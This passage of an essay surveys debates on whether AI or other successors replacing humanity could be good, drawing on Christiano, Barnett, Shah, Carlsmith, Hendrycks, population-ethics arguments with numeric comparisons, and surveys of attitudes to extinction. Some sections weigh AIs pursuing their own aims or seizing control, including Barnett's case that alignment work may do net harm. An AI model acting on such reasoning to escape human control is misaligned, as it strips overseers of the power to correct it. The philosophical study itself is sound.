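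Christiano suspects that people are too relaxed about what our successors care about because they think of AIs as children, and parents are often happy for their children to live in ways they would never have chosen. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, which people also create. We have as much reason to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxy in pursuit of some strange new version of profit as the optimist has to picture our mechanical children making strange new art among the stars.

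Neither comparison fits very well. A real corporation consists of people who have lives outside work and can refuse to do something cruel, and governments can fine it or shut it down. An automated PepsiCo would lack those restraints, so it could be much worse than the original. But unlike a corporate charter, an AI that has learned from billions of pages of human writing has something in common with a child brought up among humans.

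Christiano also describes a way to get a good successor without knowing how to make an AI do what we want, though he calls it implausible:

1. Simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until intelligent creatures build a civilisation.
2. Stop shortly before they reach our level of technology and find out whether they are nice. In particular, find out whether they would hand over their own world to creatures like us if they were in our position.
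3. If they would, show them the real world and give them control of it.

The creatures would have some advantages over us. They might think a thousand times faster, they could survive an ecological disaster as long as their computers kept working, and Christiano expects them to find it easier to build safe AI of their own. His reason for letting them out is a version of the golden rule. If we were in the simulation, we would hope that whoever was running it would let us out.

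Jessica Taylor, a commenter, saw a difficulty with the test. A civilisation that would give control to anyone isn't a safe choice, so we need one that would test its own successors carefully. We would have to predict whether it would do so without simulating everything it might simulate in turn. Christiano thinks we could learn enough by rerunning the civilisation's history under many different conditions. But if the simulated creatures can feel, each run would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger and disease, which seems a terrible amount of suffering to cause to judge a civilisation's character.

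Another reader objected that the creatures aren't really an alternative to aligned AI, since we would trust them only because we expected to like what they valued. That is mostly right, but it depends on what "aligned" means. Christiano uses the word for an AI that is trying to do what its users want. The simulated creatures would instead pursue their own plans, with enough fairness and sympathy that we could be glad to see those plans succeed. A successor could therefore share our values without obeying us or descending from us. Christiano would still prefer an obedient AI if we could build one, because people could then take their time and choose a successor later.

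### Strange aims and satisfied minds

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks these writers are too pessimistic about AIs with aims of their own. In a 2024 essay he argues roughly as follows:

1. For a total utilitarian, it matters that beings have good experiences or get what they want, and it doesn't matter whether they want the same things as humans.
2. AIs with their own aims would probably be conscious and could enjoy achieving those aims.
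3. People who controlled obedient AIs wouldn't try especially hard to fill the universe with happy beings.
4. So a total utilitarian has no strong reason to expect a better future from human control than from AIs that pursue their own aims.

On this view, a paperclip maximiser could be a civilisation of conscious beings who love making paperclips. Barnett considers a desire for paperclips no less worthy than a desire for a luxury watch, and satisfying either could make a conscious being happy. He thinks consciousness is unlikely to be rare, because octopuses and humans both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a very simple worm. He also expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human ideas about what is good.

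In his third premise, Barnett argues that very few people are total utilitarians. When people bring large numbers of other conscious beings into existence, it is usually for food. Most people would rather leave a forest alone than replace it with computers full of blissful minds. Barnett expects that if humans kept control of advanced AI, they would mainly use it to make themselves and their families richer. He doesn't claim to know that AIs would do better, but he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that AI alignment work does more harm than good by total utilitarian standards.

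In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that by far the most value will come from people who deliberately try to create it. A sheep farmer may have some contented sheep, but someone who wanted only to make sheep happy could do much better with the same land. With advanced technology, the difference might be enormous. If humans devoted 1% of their resources to creating the best lives they could, and this produced ten thousand times as much good per unit as ordinary consumption, that 1% would produce about a hundred times as much good as the other 99%. In that case, it would hardly matter that most people are selfish, and the important question would be whether humans or AIs would have the more thoughtful altruists.

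Barnett answered that selfish happiness is as good as any other, so an AI that made itself ecstatic would create as much value as an altruist who did the same for someone else. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings like themselves, so there wouldn't be many of them. He guessed that handing the future to other humans would leave between a fifth and a twentieth of the value he hoped for, and that AIs that seized control would leave between a twentieth and a hundredth.

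Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made a more general argument with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal shares, including utilitarianism. Under human control, utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the influence. If an AI's values are instead a random sample from the million, utilitarianism's expected share is a millionth, however many values the AI has. On this argument, anyone whose values already have some influence should be reluctant to hand control to such an AI.

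Barnett objected that ordinary generational change carries the same risk. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian a thousand years ago, and our great-grandchildren may not be either. Shah accepted that this is worrying, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs, because he thinks people become utilitarians partly through feeling pleasure, pain and empathy. He isn't confident that AIs will feel any of these. Pain helps humans learn, but the process that currently adjusts an AI's parameters is separate from the AI's own thinking, so the AI may never experience anything like punishment.

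Barnett and Shah meant different things by "unaligned". Barnett meant an AI that doesn't share its users' preferences but is still docile and fairly considerate, like a typical employee who doesn't share all of the boss's wishes. He said developers would keep training AIs to behave well even if alignment researchers quit, because nobody wants to buy a hostile one. Shah replied that he might well agree with Barnett if unaligned AI is like this, but he would describe it as a world where alignment had gone pretty well.

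So Barnett is closer to Yudkowsky than he first appears. His more hopeful predictions depend on AIs inheriting a good deal from humans, and the two disagree mainly about how easily that will happen. Barnett admits that an AI could understand human ideas of value without caring about them. His stronger argument is that an odd goal doesn't make a future worthless, since a conscious being can enjoy pursuing almost anything. But beings who enjoy their goals may still dislike the work. As another commenter pointed out, fear and stress could be useful to intelligent minds, and an economy might be full of both.

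### How much difference to welcome

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a series of essays, "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI" (2024), about how to treat minds very different from ours. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and spent thirteen summers among them before one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness toward the bears and wants us to bring some of it to AIs, but he also thinks we should remember that some of the creatures we treat gently may be dangerous.

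Carlsmith restates the argument for fragile values as a claim about any two agents, not just humans and machines, whose values differ slightly even after careful reflection. If one of them thoroughly reshapes the future to suit its own values, the other should expect to find the result nearly worthless. Two sisters, for example, might agree about almost everything, except that one cares a little more about pleasure and the other about knowledge. If they planned a village together, they would both want a school, a clinic and a park. But given a galaxy each and perfect technology, one might fill hers with blissful people who never read, and the other with brilliant astronomers who are rarely happy.

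If even slightly different values would be disastrous, we should be nervous about nearly everyone, including our own relatives. Someone who still trusts other humans with the future must think either that such differences aren't so disastrous, in which case some AIs may be acceptable too, or that humans would agree much more closely on reflection than they seem to now. The remaining possibility is that nobody should reshape the whole future so thoroughly, whatever their values.

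In "Being nicer than Clippy", Carlsmith develops something like the last of these. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. He points out that people with different values already have ways of living together. They leave one another's homes alone, keep their bargains and put up with neighbours whose hobbies they find pointless. None of this requires them to think the hobbies are valuable. He hopes humans will be a species that aliens wouldn't have to fear the way we fear a paperclip maximiser.

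This suggests that a tolerant person should welcome any neighbour, however strange, who leaves room for other people. But that standard is for people who live side by side. When humans are gone, our toleration of the successors no longer protects anything, and the outcome depends on how they treat one another and what they do with the world. A tolerant person therefore has reason to be much fussier about a replacement than about a neighbour. They might be fairly happy with a successor civilisation that contained many different ways of life, since at least some would probably be good.

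### Distinct minds and copies

Yudkowsky's violinist repeats a single experience through time, but a civilisation could also repeat a single mind across space, by finding the happiest possible person and making a trillion copies. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a theory of what would be wrong with this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, treats a person or a community as a pattern of memories, relationships, projects and traits, which other beings can carry to a greater or lesser degree. An agent with pattern *u* should try to maximise

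*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is how well a being *i* is doing and *c*ᵤ(*i*), its connectedness, is the share of the pattern it carries. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same. Hendrycks thinks the right answer lies in between.

Hendrycks's preferred way of measuring connectedness divides the credit for each piece of the pattern equally among all the beings who carry it. A wife gets a lot of credit for remembering her early years with her spouse if only the two of them remember those years, but nobody gets much for knowing English. A thousand identical copies of a mind share the credit that one would have had. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact.

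Suppose a community's members each have a welfare of 10, and only 10% of the community's pattern is generic knowledge that any newcomer would share. Together the members carry the whole pattern, so on this view the future is worth 10 to the community. Strangers who replaced them would carry only the generic 10%, however many there were, so even with a welfare of 20 each they would make the future worth only 2. Replacement would be worthwhile only if the strangers were more than ten times as well off as the original members.

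Hendrycks uses similar arithmetic against a crowd of a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If they joined a happy community, they would take some of the credit for its generic knowledge from members who are much better off, so the total would fall. Under his formula, the total would rise if the newcomers were happier than the existing members. The argument therefore works better against the crowd of AIs than against Shiller's creatures, whom the community would have some reason to welcome as neighbours, though still not as replacements.

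The theory explains well why one might regret losing distinct people even if happier ones took their place, but it has some awful consequences. Because it divides credit among identical copies, it implies that a thousand copies of a mind in agony are no worse than one. Yet each copy of a mind might feel its own pain, unlike a copy of *Hamlet*. Hendrycks also estimates connectedness for a typical person, giving the family dog 0.0038 and all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together 0.0049, so the dog's welfare counts for about three quarters as much as theirs. He says these figures are only illustrative, and that we have further reasons not to harm strangers because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty. Even so, these consequences are a serious objection to relying on the theory to oppose replacement.

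Hendrycks accepts that the community may change. He wants AIs to join it gradually, through particular jobs and friendships, and to have little autonomy until they have joined. By then they would carry much of the pattern themselves. If humans later had fewer and fewer children, his theory might imply that little had been lost, because the successors would no longer be strangers.

### What "unrelated to humanity" takes away

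People often say it would be worse if our successors had nothing to do with us. This could mean that they don't descend from us, don't remember us, or don't care about the things we care about. The most likely successors differ in which of these connections to us they would have.

| Successors | Human ancestors | Memory of humanity | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans after ten thousand years of enhancement | Yes | Probably | Perhaps |
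| AIs that learned from human writing | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Animals that evolve after humans die out | No, only distant relatives | At most what they dig up | Perhaps a few |
| Aliens who evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness | No | No | Several important ones |

The aliens in the last row come from Yudkowsky, who names those three as among the most important human qualities and says we might want to be friends with a species that had evolved them separately. So he doesn't think good values have to come from us, but he thinks they are very unlikely to turn up in a machine unless its makers put them there.

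Ancestry seems to matter least to how good the future is. If our descendants removed their capacity for boredom and spent eternity finishing the same concerto, their human ancestry would be little comfort. Ancestry can still matter a great deal to someone like Panickssery, or to anyone who shares Williams's loyalty to humanity, but they don't have to claim that it makes the successors' lives better.

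Memory is more useful, because successors who remember us can finish what we started. This is what Scheffler's historian would want from the robots who read her books, and it is a large part of what Hendrycks means by carrying a pattern. But successors could know about people without caring about them. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might be able to recite every love letter ever written, but it would still value the paper only as fuel.

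That leaves shared values, which the writers in this section mostly emphasise. The successors wouldn't need to agree with us about everything. We don't agree with the people of 1500 about slavery or witches, and few of us wish they had made their opinions permanent. It would probably be enough if the successors enjoyed their lives, cared about one another, took an interest in the real world and kept finding new things to do in it. Such a civilisation could be a better future than the plateau even if it had never heard of us, but one that was merely conscious and content might not be.

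One advantage of the plateau is that we already know what its people would care about. Life there might be repetitive too, since a million generations would grow up, fall in love and grow old in much the same way. But a girl could still enjoy her first snow even though ten billion children had seen snow before her, and she may grow up to write a song about it that none of them thought of. The repetition would count against the plateau under Hendrycks's formula if people's lives really were interchangeable, as they might be in Bernal's eternity of "methodical enjoyment".

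## Whether new lives can make up for the end of humanity

Successors who cared about one another and took an interest in the world might have a better future than a humanity that has stopped advancing. But the case for creating them depends on whether adding a happy life makes the world better. Philosophers disagree about this, and some on each side find their answer obvious.

### Making people happy and making happy people

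Critics used to say that utilitarianism would oblige us to have as many children as possible, so long as the children were more happy than miserable. The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that Bentham and Mill wanted whoever exists, now or later, to be as happy as possible, which leaves open how many people there should be.

Narveson imagines that the king of a country called Fervia promises a great increase in the happiness of the Fervians, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. Average happiness will rise, but the existing Fervians have no reason to celebrate, because none of them will be happier. Narveson thinks the same is true of having a happy child. Being born doesn't make the child happier than it was before, because it didn't exist before. The average would rise again if the king then persuaded the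 original Fervians to stop having children and leave the country to the Martians, which is roughly what Shiller proposes for humanity.

In a later paper, Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) thinks this intuition of neutrality is the most common one on the subject. Frick also discusses it.

Narveson is just as neutral about continuing humanity. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones, and Narveson called this a matter of taste. He also denied that utilitarianism makes a universe with people in it morally better than one without. So he gives no more reason to create later generations of an unadvancing humanity than to create its successors. He allows that people might have a duty to have children if everyone else would suffer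 without them, though successors could look after the last humans instead.

The story about Fervia shows that a new person's happiness isn't an improvement *for* anyone, but it could still be good as an outcome. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit says the disagreement is about whether a principle of beneficence should tell us to benefit people or simply to increase happiness. Narveson's argument is convincing only to someone who already prefers the first.

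### Why misery seems different

Few of those who are neutral about making happy people are also neutral about making miserable ones, and philosophers call this difference the asymmetry.

Narveson explains it by looking at how people break a duty. A duty to relieve suffering is a duty to help someone if they are suffering. A couple who knowingly have a child who will live in agony break it, because someone now exists whose misery they could have prevented. If a couple could have had a happy child but didn't, they haven't failed anyone, because there is nobody they could have made happier.

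Even very happy people get headaches, so if a child's suffering counts against creating it and its happiness counts for nothing, it would be wrong to have almost any child. We can avoid this conclusion by saying that happiness can make up for suffering in the same life. But then the child's happiness counts for something before the child exists, and it isn't clear why it should stop counting once it has cancelled out the suffering.

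### Choices that change who exists

The non-identity problem, which came up in the case of the man with dementia in the year 9000, applies to almost every choice with large effects on the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that even a split second's delay in conception would probably have produced a different child. If an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, it seems we cannot wrong distant generations as long as their lives are worth living.

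In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) retells two cases from Parfit. One woman is pregnant, and a pill with no side effects would cure her fetus of a condition that will otherwise make the child's life significantly worse. Another woman isn't yet pregnant, and her child will have the same condition unless she waits three months before conceiving. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Many people would say that they have acted equally wrongly, although only the first child could have been better off, since waiting would have produced a different child. If so, the life that this other child would have led must matter. Singer concludes that we should move towards the total view.

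The cases require only a small change to neutrality. Each woman has one child whatever she does, so the cases show that it matters how well off the next person is, not that it is good to have more people. Someone could remain neutral about extra people but say that, when the same number will exist either way, it is worse if they are worse off. Even this helps Shiller. A generation that is going to raise ten billion children of some kind, and could raise artificial ones with much better lives than human ones, is in much the same position as the second woman. Neutrality about extra people would not justify choosing the human children, so the generation would need some other reason, such as the parents' attachment to children of their own kind.

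Other solutions to the problem help Shiller less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers explain what is wrong in such cases by the agent's motives or character. If the second woman is at fault because she doesn't care enough about her child, people who go on having human children because they love them may not be at fault.

### Replacing pigs and replacing people

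In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating meat by saying that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", because without that demand there would be hardly any pigs. Singer calls the underlying idea the replaceability argument. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy pig and breeds another that will live just as pleasantly, the new pig's life is supposed to make up for what the old one lost.

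Singer warns that this argument supports much more than people who use it to defend eating bacon would like. If it is good to create happy lives, it is presumably good to create as many as the planet can hold. Small happy animals might then replace almost all humans, as ants do in Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion".

Singer thinks some animals may be replaceable but persons are not. An animal with no idea of itself as existing over time can't want to go on living, so a painless death doesn't thwart any such wish. But if a woman who wants to finish her degree and see her daughter grow up dies, another person's birth doesn't make up for what she loses. Singer once suggested applying the total view to beings that aren't self-aware and a person-affecting view to those that are. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) notes that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition of his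 book.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why newly created wishes couldn't outweigh a person's wish to live, if other people's existing wishes can. Singer answered with what he calls the debit model. Creating a desire is like running up a debt, and satisfying it only pays the debt off. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. This would explain the asymmetry, because a miserable child's life leaves large debts unpaid, while a happy child's life merely breaks even. But nobody satisfies every desire, so the model implies that even the best life ends slightly in debt, and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds that pleasure, love and other goods have some value that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, and that this can make a life worth starting.

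Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this addition brings back the problem that the debit model was meant to solve. If the good things in a new life can outweigh the desires it will leave unsatisfied, then enough of them can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. People would then be replaceable, even if it took many new people to replace one. But if no amount of good can outweigh an unsatisfied desire, it is wrong to have children.

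McMahan also thinks the debit model misdescribes many desires. A patient may want a painkiller only if she is going to live, and taking it just removes something bad. But she may also want to finish planting her garden, which gives her a reason to live. We begin life without any desires of the second kind. If satisfying them only cancelled the debt created by acquiring them, nobody's life could be good on Singer's account of preferences.

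McMahan still believes that persons aren't replaceable, and defends this on other grounds. Even if Singer's account worked, it would protect living people rather than humanity, because people who haven't been conceived don't yet want anything. If humanity gently dwindled, the only wishes at stake would be those of the living, some of whom would want grandchildren or want humanity to continue.

### The two futures in numbers

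Suppose the plateau lasts for a million years, and each generation has ten billion people who live for a hundred years. That is ten thousand generations, or 10¹⁴ lives. Each life has a welfare of 50, on a scale where 0 is what *Population Ethics* calls a "neutral life". The replacement has 10¹⁵ successors, each with a welfare of 80. Bostrom's estimates would allow vastly more successors.

Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would also need to know how much suffering these lives contain. Suppose each human life has 70 units of good and 20 of suffering, while each successor's life has 85 of good and 5 of suffering.

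| View | Plateau | Replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁶ | Replacement is 16 times as good |
| Average | 50 | 80 | Replacement is better |
| Critical level of 40 | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Replacement is 40 times as good |
| Critical level of 60 | −10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Replacement is better, and the plateau is worse than nothing |
| Person-affecting, if the successors kill everyone | Nobody loses | Ten billion people lose about 25 each | Replacement is worse |
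| Person-affecting, if humanity dwindles contentedly | Nobody loses | Nobody loses | Neither is worse |
| Least suffering | 2 × 10¹⁵ units of suffering | 5 × 10¹⁵ units of suffering | Plateau is better, and nothing is better still |

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each life's welfare before adding up the results, so a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above *c*. Raising *c* from 40 to 60 changes whether the plateau counts as good, but not which future ranks higher. The plateau ranks higher only when *c* is above about 83. Both futures then count as bad, and the plateau is less bad because it contains fewer lives.

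The average view should include everyone who has ever lived. Including the hundred billion or so past humans would barely change the figures in the table, but including all past animals would change them a great deal, because they vastly outnumber both the people and the successors. If past lives have an average welfare of *a*, then adding *n* lives at welfare *w* changes the average almost in proportion to *n*(*w* − *a*), because *n* is tiny compared with the number of past lives. The average view would then rank the two futures as a critical-level view does with its level at *a*.

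On the person-affecting view, whether the replacement is worse depends on how humanity ends. If the successors killed ten billion people who were halfway through their lives, each victim would lose about 25 units of welfare, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ in all. The total view counts this loss too, but it is only about one three-hundred-thousandth of what the replacement gains. If humanity dwindled instead, the replacement would still be worse on a person-affecting view if the last humans were each slightly lonelier than they would have been on the plateau and nothing made up for it. This would be true however happy the replacement's 10¹⁵ inhabitants were.

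The successors suffer more in total because there are ten times as many, although each suffers only a quarter as much as a human. A less extreme view would let happiness make up for suffering but give suffering extra weight. With a weight of ten, a human life would be worth 70 − 200, or −130, and a successor's would be worth 85 − 50, or 35. Replacement would then be good and the plateau terrible. The plateau becomes as good as replacement only when suffering counts 26 times as much as happiness, and at that weight both futures are worse than nothing.

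### Successors who feel nothing, or feel terrible

The successors might not feel anything. If the chance that they do is *p*, the replacement's expected total is *p* × 8 × 10¹⁶, which exceeds the plateau's 5 × 10¹⁵ when *p* is more than 1/16, or about 6%. The median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a far higher chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2100, though a system could have experiences without being sentient.

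Replacement is harder to justify on the average view. If earlier lives had an average welfare of 20 and the successors feel nothing, the average stays at 20. The replacement's expected average is therefore 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 only when *p* is above a half. A critical level of 60 makes replacement easier to justify, because the plateau then counts as bad and even successors who were certain to feel nothing would be an improvement.

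Suppose instead that all the successors feel, but that a fraction *f* of them have a welfare of −80. The replacement's total is then 8 × 10¹⁶ × (1 − 2*f*), so the replacement is better on the total view as long as *f* is below 15/32, or about 0.47. Just below that threshold, nearly 4.7 × 10¹⁴ successors would have lives as bad as the others' are good. That is more than four times the number of people who would ever have lived on the plateau, and it seems an extraordinary amount of suffering to accept for a slightly larger total. If the miserable lives counted ten times as much, the threshold would fall to about 0.085, and if they counted a hundred times as much, to about 0.009.

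The two doubts compound each other. On the total view, the replacement is better only if *p*(1 − 2*f*) is more than 1/16, where *p* is the chance that the successors feel anything and *f* is the share of them who would be miserable. If *p* is 10%, the replacement is better only if *f* is below about 19%.

### How far the numbers settle it

The total view would rank the plateau above the replacement if the plateau lasted more than 16 million years instead of one million, because it adds 5 × 10¹¹ to its total welfare every century. That is a small part of the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable. But the successors might last longer too, and they could presumably leave Earth. The ranking therefore depends on how long each future would last, which nobody knows.

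The number of successors matters just as much. If there were fewer than about 6 × 10¹³ of them, the plateau would be better on the total view, even though every successor would still be better off than any human. Each population's average in the table would be unchanged, so someone who compares only those averages would still prefer the replacement.

The sums also put 80 for a successor and 50 for a human on the same scale. People can't measure one another's happiness very precisely, even though their nervous systems are similar. For a mind without hormones or a childhood, it isn't clear what evidence would distinguish an 80 from a 20. An error of that size would change the ranking on the average view but not on the total view, where successors at 20 would still have four times the plateau's total welfare.

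The table also omits other animals. The draft post *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* cites estimates of about 10¹⁸ sentient animals alive at any time. Over a million years, the replacement's advantage of 7.5 × 10¹⁶ would disappear if the change made each year of an animal's life worse by about one seven-millionth of the value of a human year on the plateau. The post considers a world that nobody takes over after humans disappear. Factory farming would end, but wild animals might become more numerous, and another species might eventually build farms. Successors who stayed in charge could make animals' lives much better or much worse than they would be in that world.

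Adding up happiness also leaves out promises, rights, and the final value that Frick finds in humanity. To include that value, someone would have to decide how many units of happiness humanity is worth, and their answer would probably depend on the conclusion they wanted.

### What each view costs

The total view is the most favorable to the replacement, but its best-known problem appears if the successors are less happy. With 10¹⁵ successors, a welfare of just over 5 each is enough to beat the plateau, and with 10¹⁸, a welfare of 0.01 each is enough. Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes him as saying that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members'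 lives are barely worth living.

The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. If we raise the plateau's 10¹⁴ people from 50 to 51 and add 10¹⁶ people at 1, who are glad to be alive, the result hardly seems worse. If we then share welfare out so that everyone has 1.5, total and average welfare rise and everyone is equal, which looks like an improvement. But we have replaced a comfortable population with a much larger one whose lives are only just worth living. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) accepts this conclusion and argues that our intuition against it may be distorted. That is plausible, since nobody can picture 10¹⁶ people. But anyone who distrusts intuitions about enormous numbers should also be wary of preferring the replacement because it contains so many lives.

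With a critical level of 40, lives that are barely worth living no longer count in an outcome's favour, but enough lives at 41 can still outweigh any number at 80. A level of 60 has a worse consequence. Fifteen people with a welfare of 50 count for −150, while one person with a welfare of −80 counts for −140, so it would be better to create the one miserable person than the fifteen contented ones. It would also be better for humanity to die out tomorrow with no successors than to enjoy a million comfortable years at a welfare of 50.

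The average view also implies that creating miserable lives can be an improvement. If earlier lives had an average welfare of −80, adding people at −50 would raise the average. The view further implies that we might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have children.

Anyone who holds a strict person-affecting view has to be indifferent to extinction when it harms nobody. Narveson accepted this, and some people who dislike arguments that add up the value of lives in the distant future may accept it too.

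Neutrality also has a logical problem. Suppose that adding successors at a welfare level of 80 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same successors at 60. Then the two additions must be equally good, even though every successor would prefer the first. Broome shares the intuition but argues that this version of it is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender could instead say that a world with the successors is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one without them. But if their lives make the two worlds that hard to compare, it may also be hard to say that a replacement that begins with a massacre is worse than the plateau.

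Someone who wants only to minimise suffering would have to consider a million years of happiness worse than an empty world if one child had a headache. Giving suffering extra weight is much more reasonable, but nobody has a principled way to choose the weight, and the plateau is worth having if suffering counts three times as much as happiness but not if it counts four times as much.

### Whether recent work helps

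Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a first draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, tries to avoid several of these problems by valuing variety. MacAskill imagines a map of every possible kind of experience. Each good experience lights up its own place on the map and the places nearby, but extra light in the same place adds less and less brightness. In his simplest example, an intensity of *x* gives a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and brightness never reaches 1. A world's value is its total brightness over the whole map, minus a similar figure for suffering. With nine kinds of experience, the value of a world of identical beings never exceeds 6, however many there are, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

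This blocks the argument for the repugnant conclusion, because sharing welfare out until everyone has 1.5 would remove the wonderful experiences and leave much of the map dark. MacAskill has to assume that mildly pleasant experiences can light only a limited part of the map. He gives some independent reasons for this assumption, but admits that he also makes it to get the result he wants. Because the value of a world has an upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous number of successors can't outweigh every certain good, unlike on the total view.

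The view counts against successors who are all copies of one blissful mind, and it could count in favour of varied ones. Another million years of human life would mostly add experiences similar to those people have already had, whereas strange new minds might have kinds of experience that have never existed. MacAskill suggests, though, that the diminishing returns might not matter until there were trillions of trillions of trillions of near-identical beings. If he is right, 10¹⁵ successors are so few that his view and the total view would have almost the same implications.

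He acknowledges that suffering is the main difficulty. If additional suffering matters less and less, then in a universe already full of it, one barely happy life could justify adding a vast amount of similar suffering. If the badness of suffering doesn't diminish in this way, a minute chance of enough suffering can outweigh a nearly certain utopia. Anyone worried about hundreds of trillions of miserable successors has reason to dislike both versions.

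It would be unreasonable to wait for a view with no counterintuitive implications. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears report in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that, according to formal results, every possible approach has at least one implication that seems counterintuitive. Recent criticism has probably weakened Singer's debit model most, because McMahan's objections apply even to ordinary happy lives. The total view, or a view close to it at moderate population sizes, still gives the most straightforward account of why the successors' happiness would be good. But it gives living people almost no protection, and McMahan's argument suggests that giving extra weight to their wish to live won't be enough to protect them when the successors would outnumber them a hundred thousand to one.

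So it seems best to count the successors' happiness as a real gain and to treat killing people as a wrong that such gains can't simply outweigh. This rules out replacement by massacre without making us indifferent to whether anyone exists in the future. It doesn't rule out a decline that everyone accepts. In that case, new lives could make up for the end of humanity if they were worth more than what is lost when there are no more humans, but none of these theories gives a figure for that loss.

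## What people judge when they are asked

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how bad it would be if humanity died out, but no published survey seems to have asked anyone to choose between a humanity that stops advancing and its replacement. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) may come closest, with a question about the universe put to 1,099 American adults. One possible answer was "one without humans", but that could also describe an empty universe. The studies below address parts of the comparison.

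### How bad extinction seems

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two nuclear wars. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% dead and everyone dead.

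With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80% of them would kill 6.4 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill 1.6 billion more. Someone who mostly minds the deaths should therefore see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% dead and extinction. The second difference should seem greater to someone who mostly minds losing humanity's future, because a fifth of humanity could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

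They randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to one of five versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
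| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survives | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity eventually enjoys a very long utopia if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues think most people focus on the victims. People feel less for zebras, and sterilisation kills nobody, so in those versions it is easier to notice what else would be lost. The American sterilisation result is weaker evidence because it didn't differ significantly from the result for the plain version.

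The version in which a catastrophe sterilises people is the closest to a gentle replacement, and even then most participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But it differs from a gentle replacement because sterilising people against their will harms them, and nobody takes humanity's place afterwards.

The utopia version describes a future "better than today in every conceivable way", which is far from the plateau. The reminder about a long future is probably closer, because in a separate study of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present if humanity survived. People who think about a long human future may therefore already be imagining something close to the plateau, and they seem to mind losing it less than losing a utopia. Only the utopia version included the statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and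 culture. This may explain some of the difference, and successors who remembered us could prevent much of that loss.

The same 183 people said whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). An average so near the middle could reflect strong disagreement, but it gives little support to the claim that the total view is common sense.

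Most people think human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans about humans going extinct in the next hundred years, and 69% said this would be bad, 6% good and 25% neither. The answers of 143 people in China were similar, at 70%, 9% and 21%. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, though on average they considered even painless extinction bad. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. That reason is much weaker if successors carry on our sciences and read our books. But the questions were about extinction in general, so someone who called it bad may have been assuming that nothing would replace us.

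### Choosing between humans and animals

For *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked 622 children and adults whom to save when they couldn't save everyone. Almost all the adults chose one human even over a hundred dogs or pigs. Many of the children, aged five to nine, valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would have saved ten pigs rather than one person. The researchers concluded that people probably learn from their society to value humans so much more than animals.

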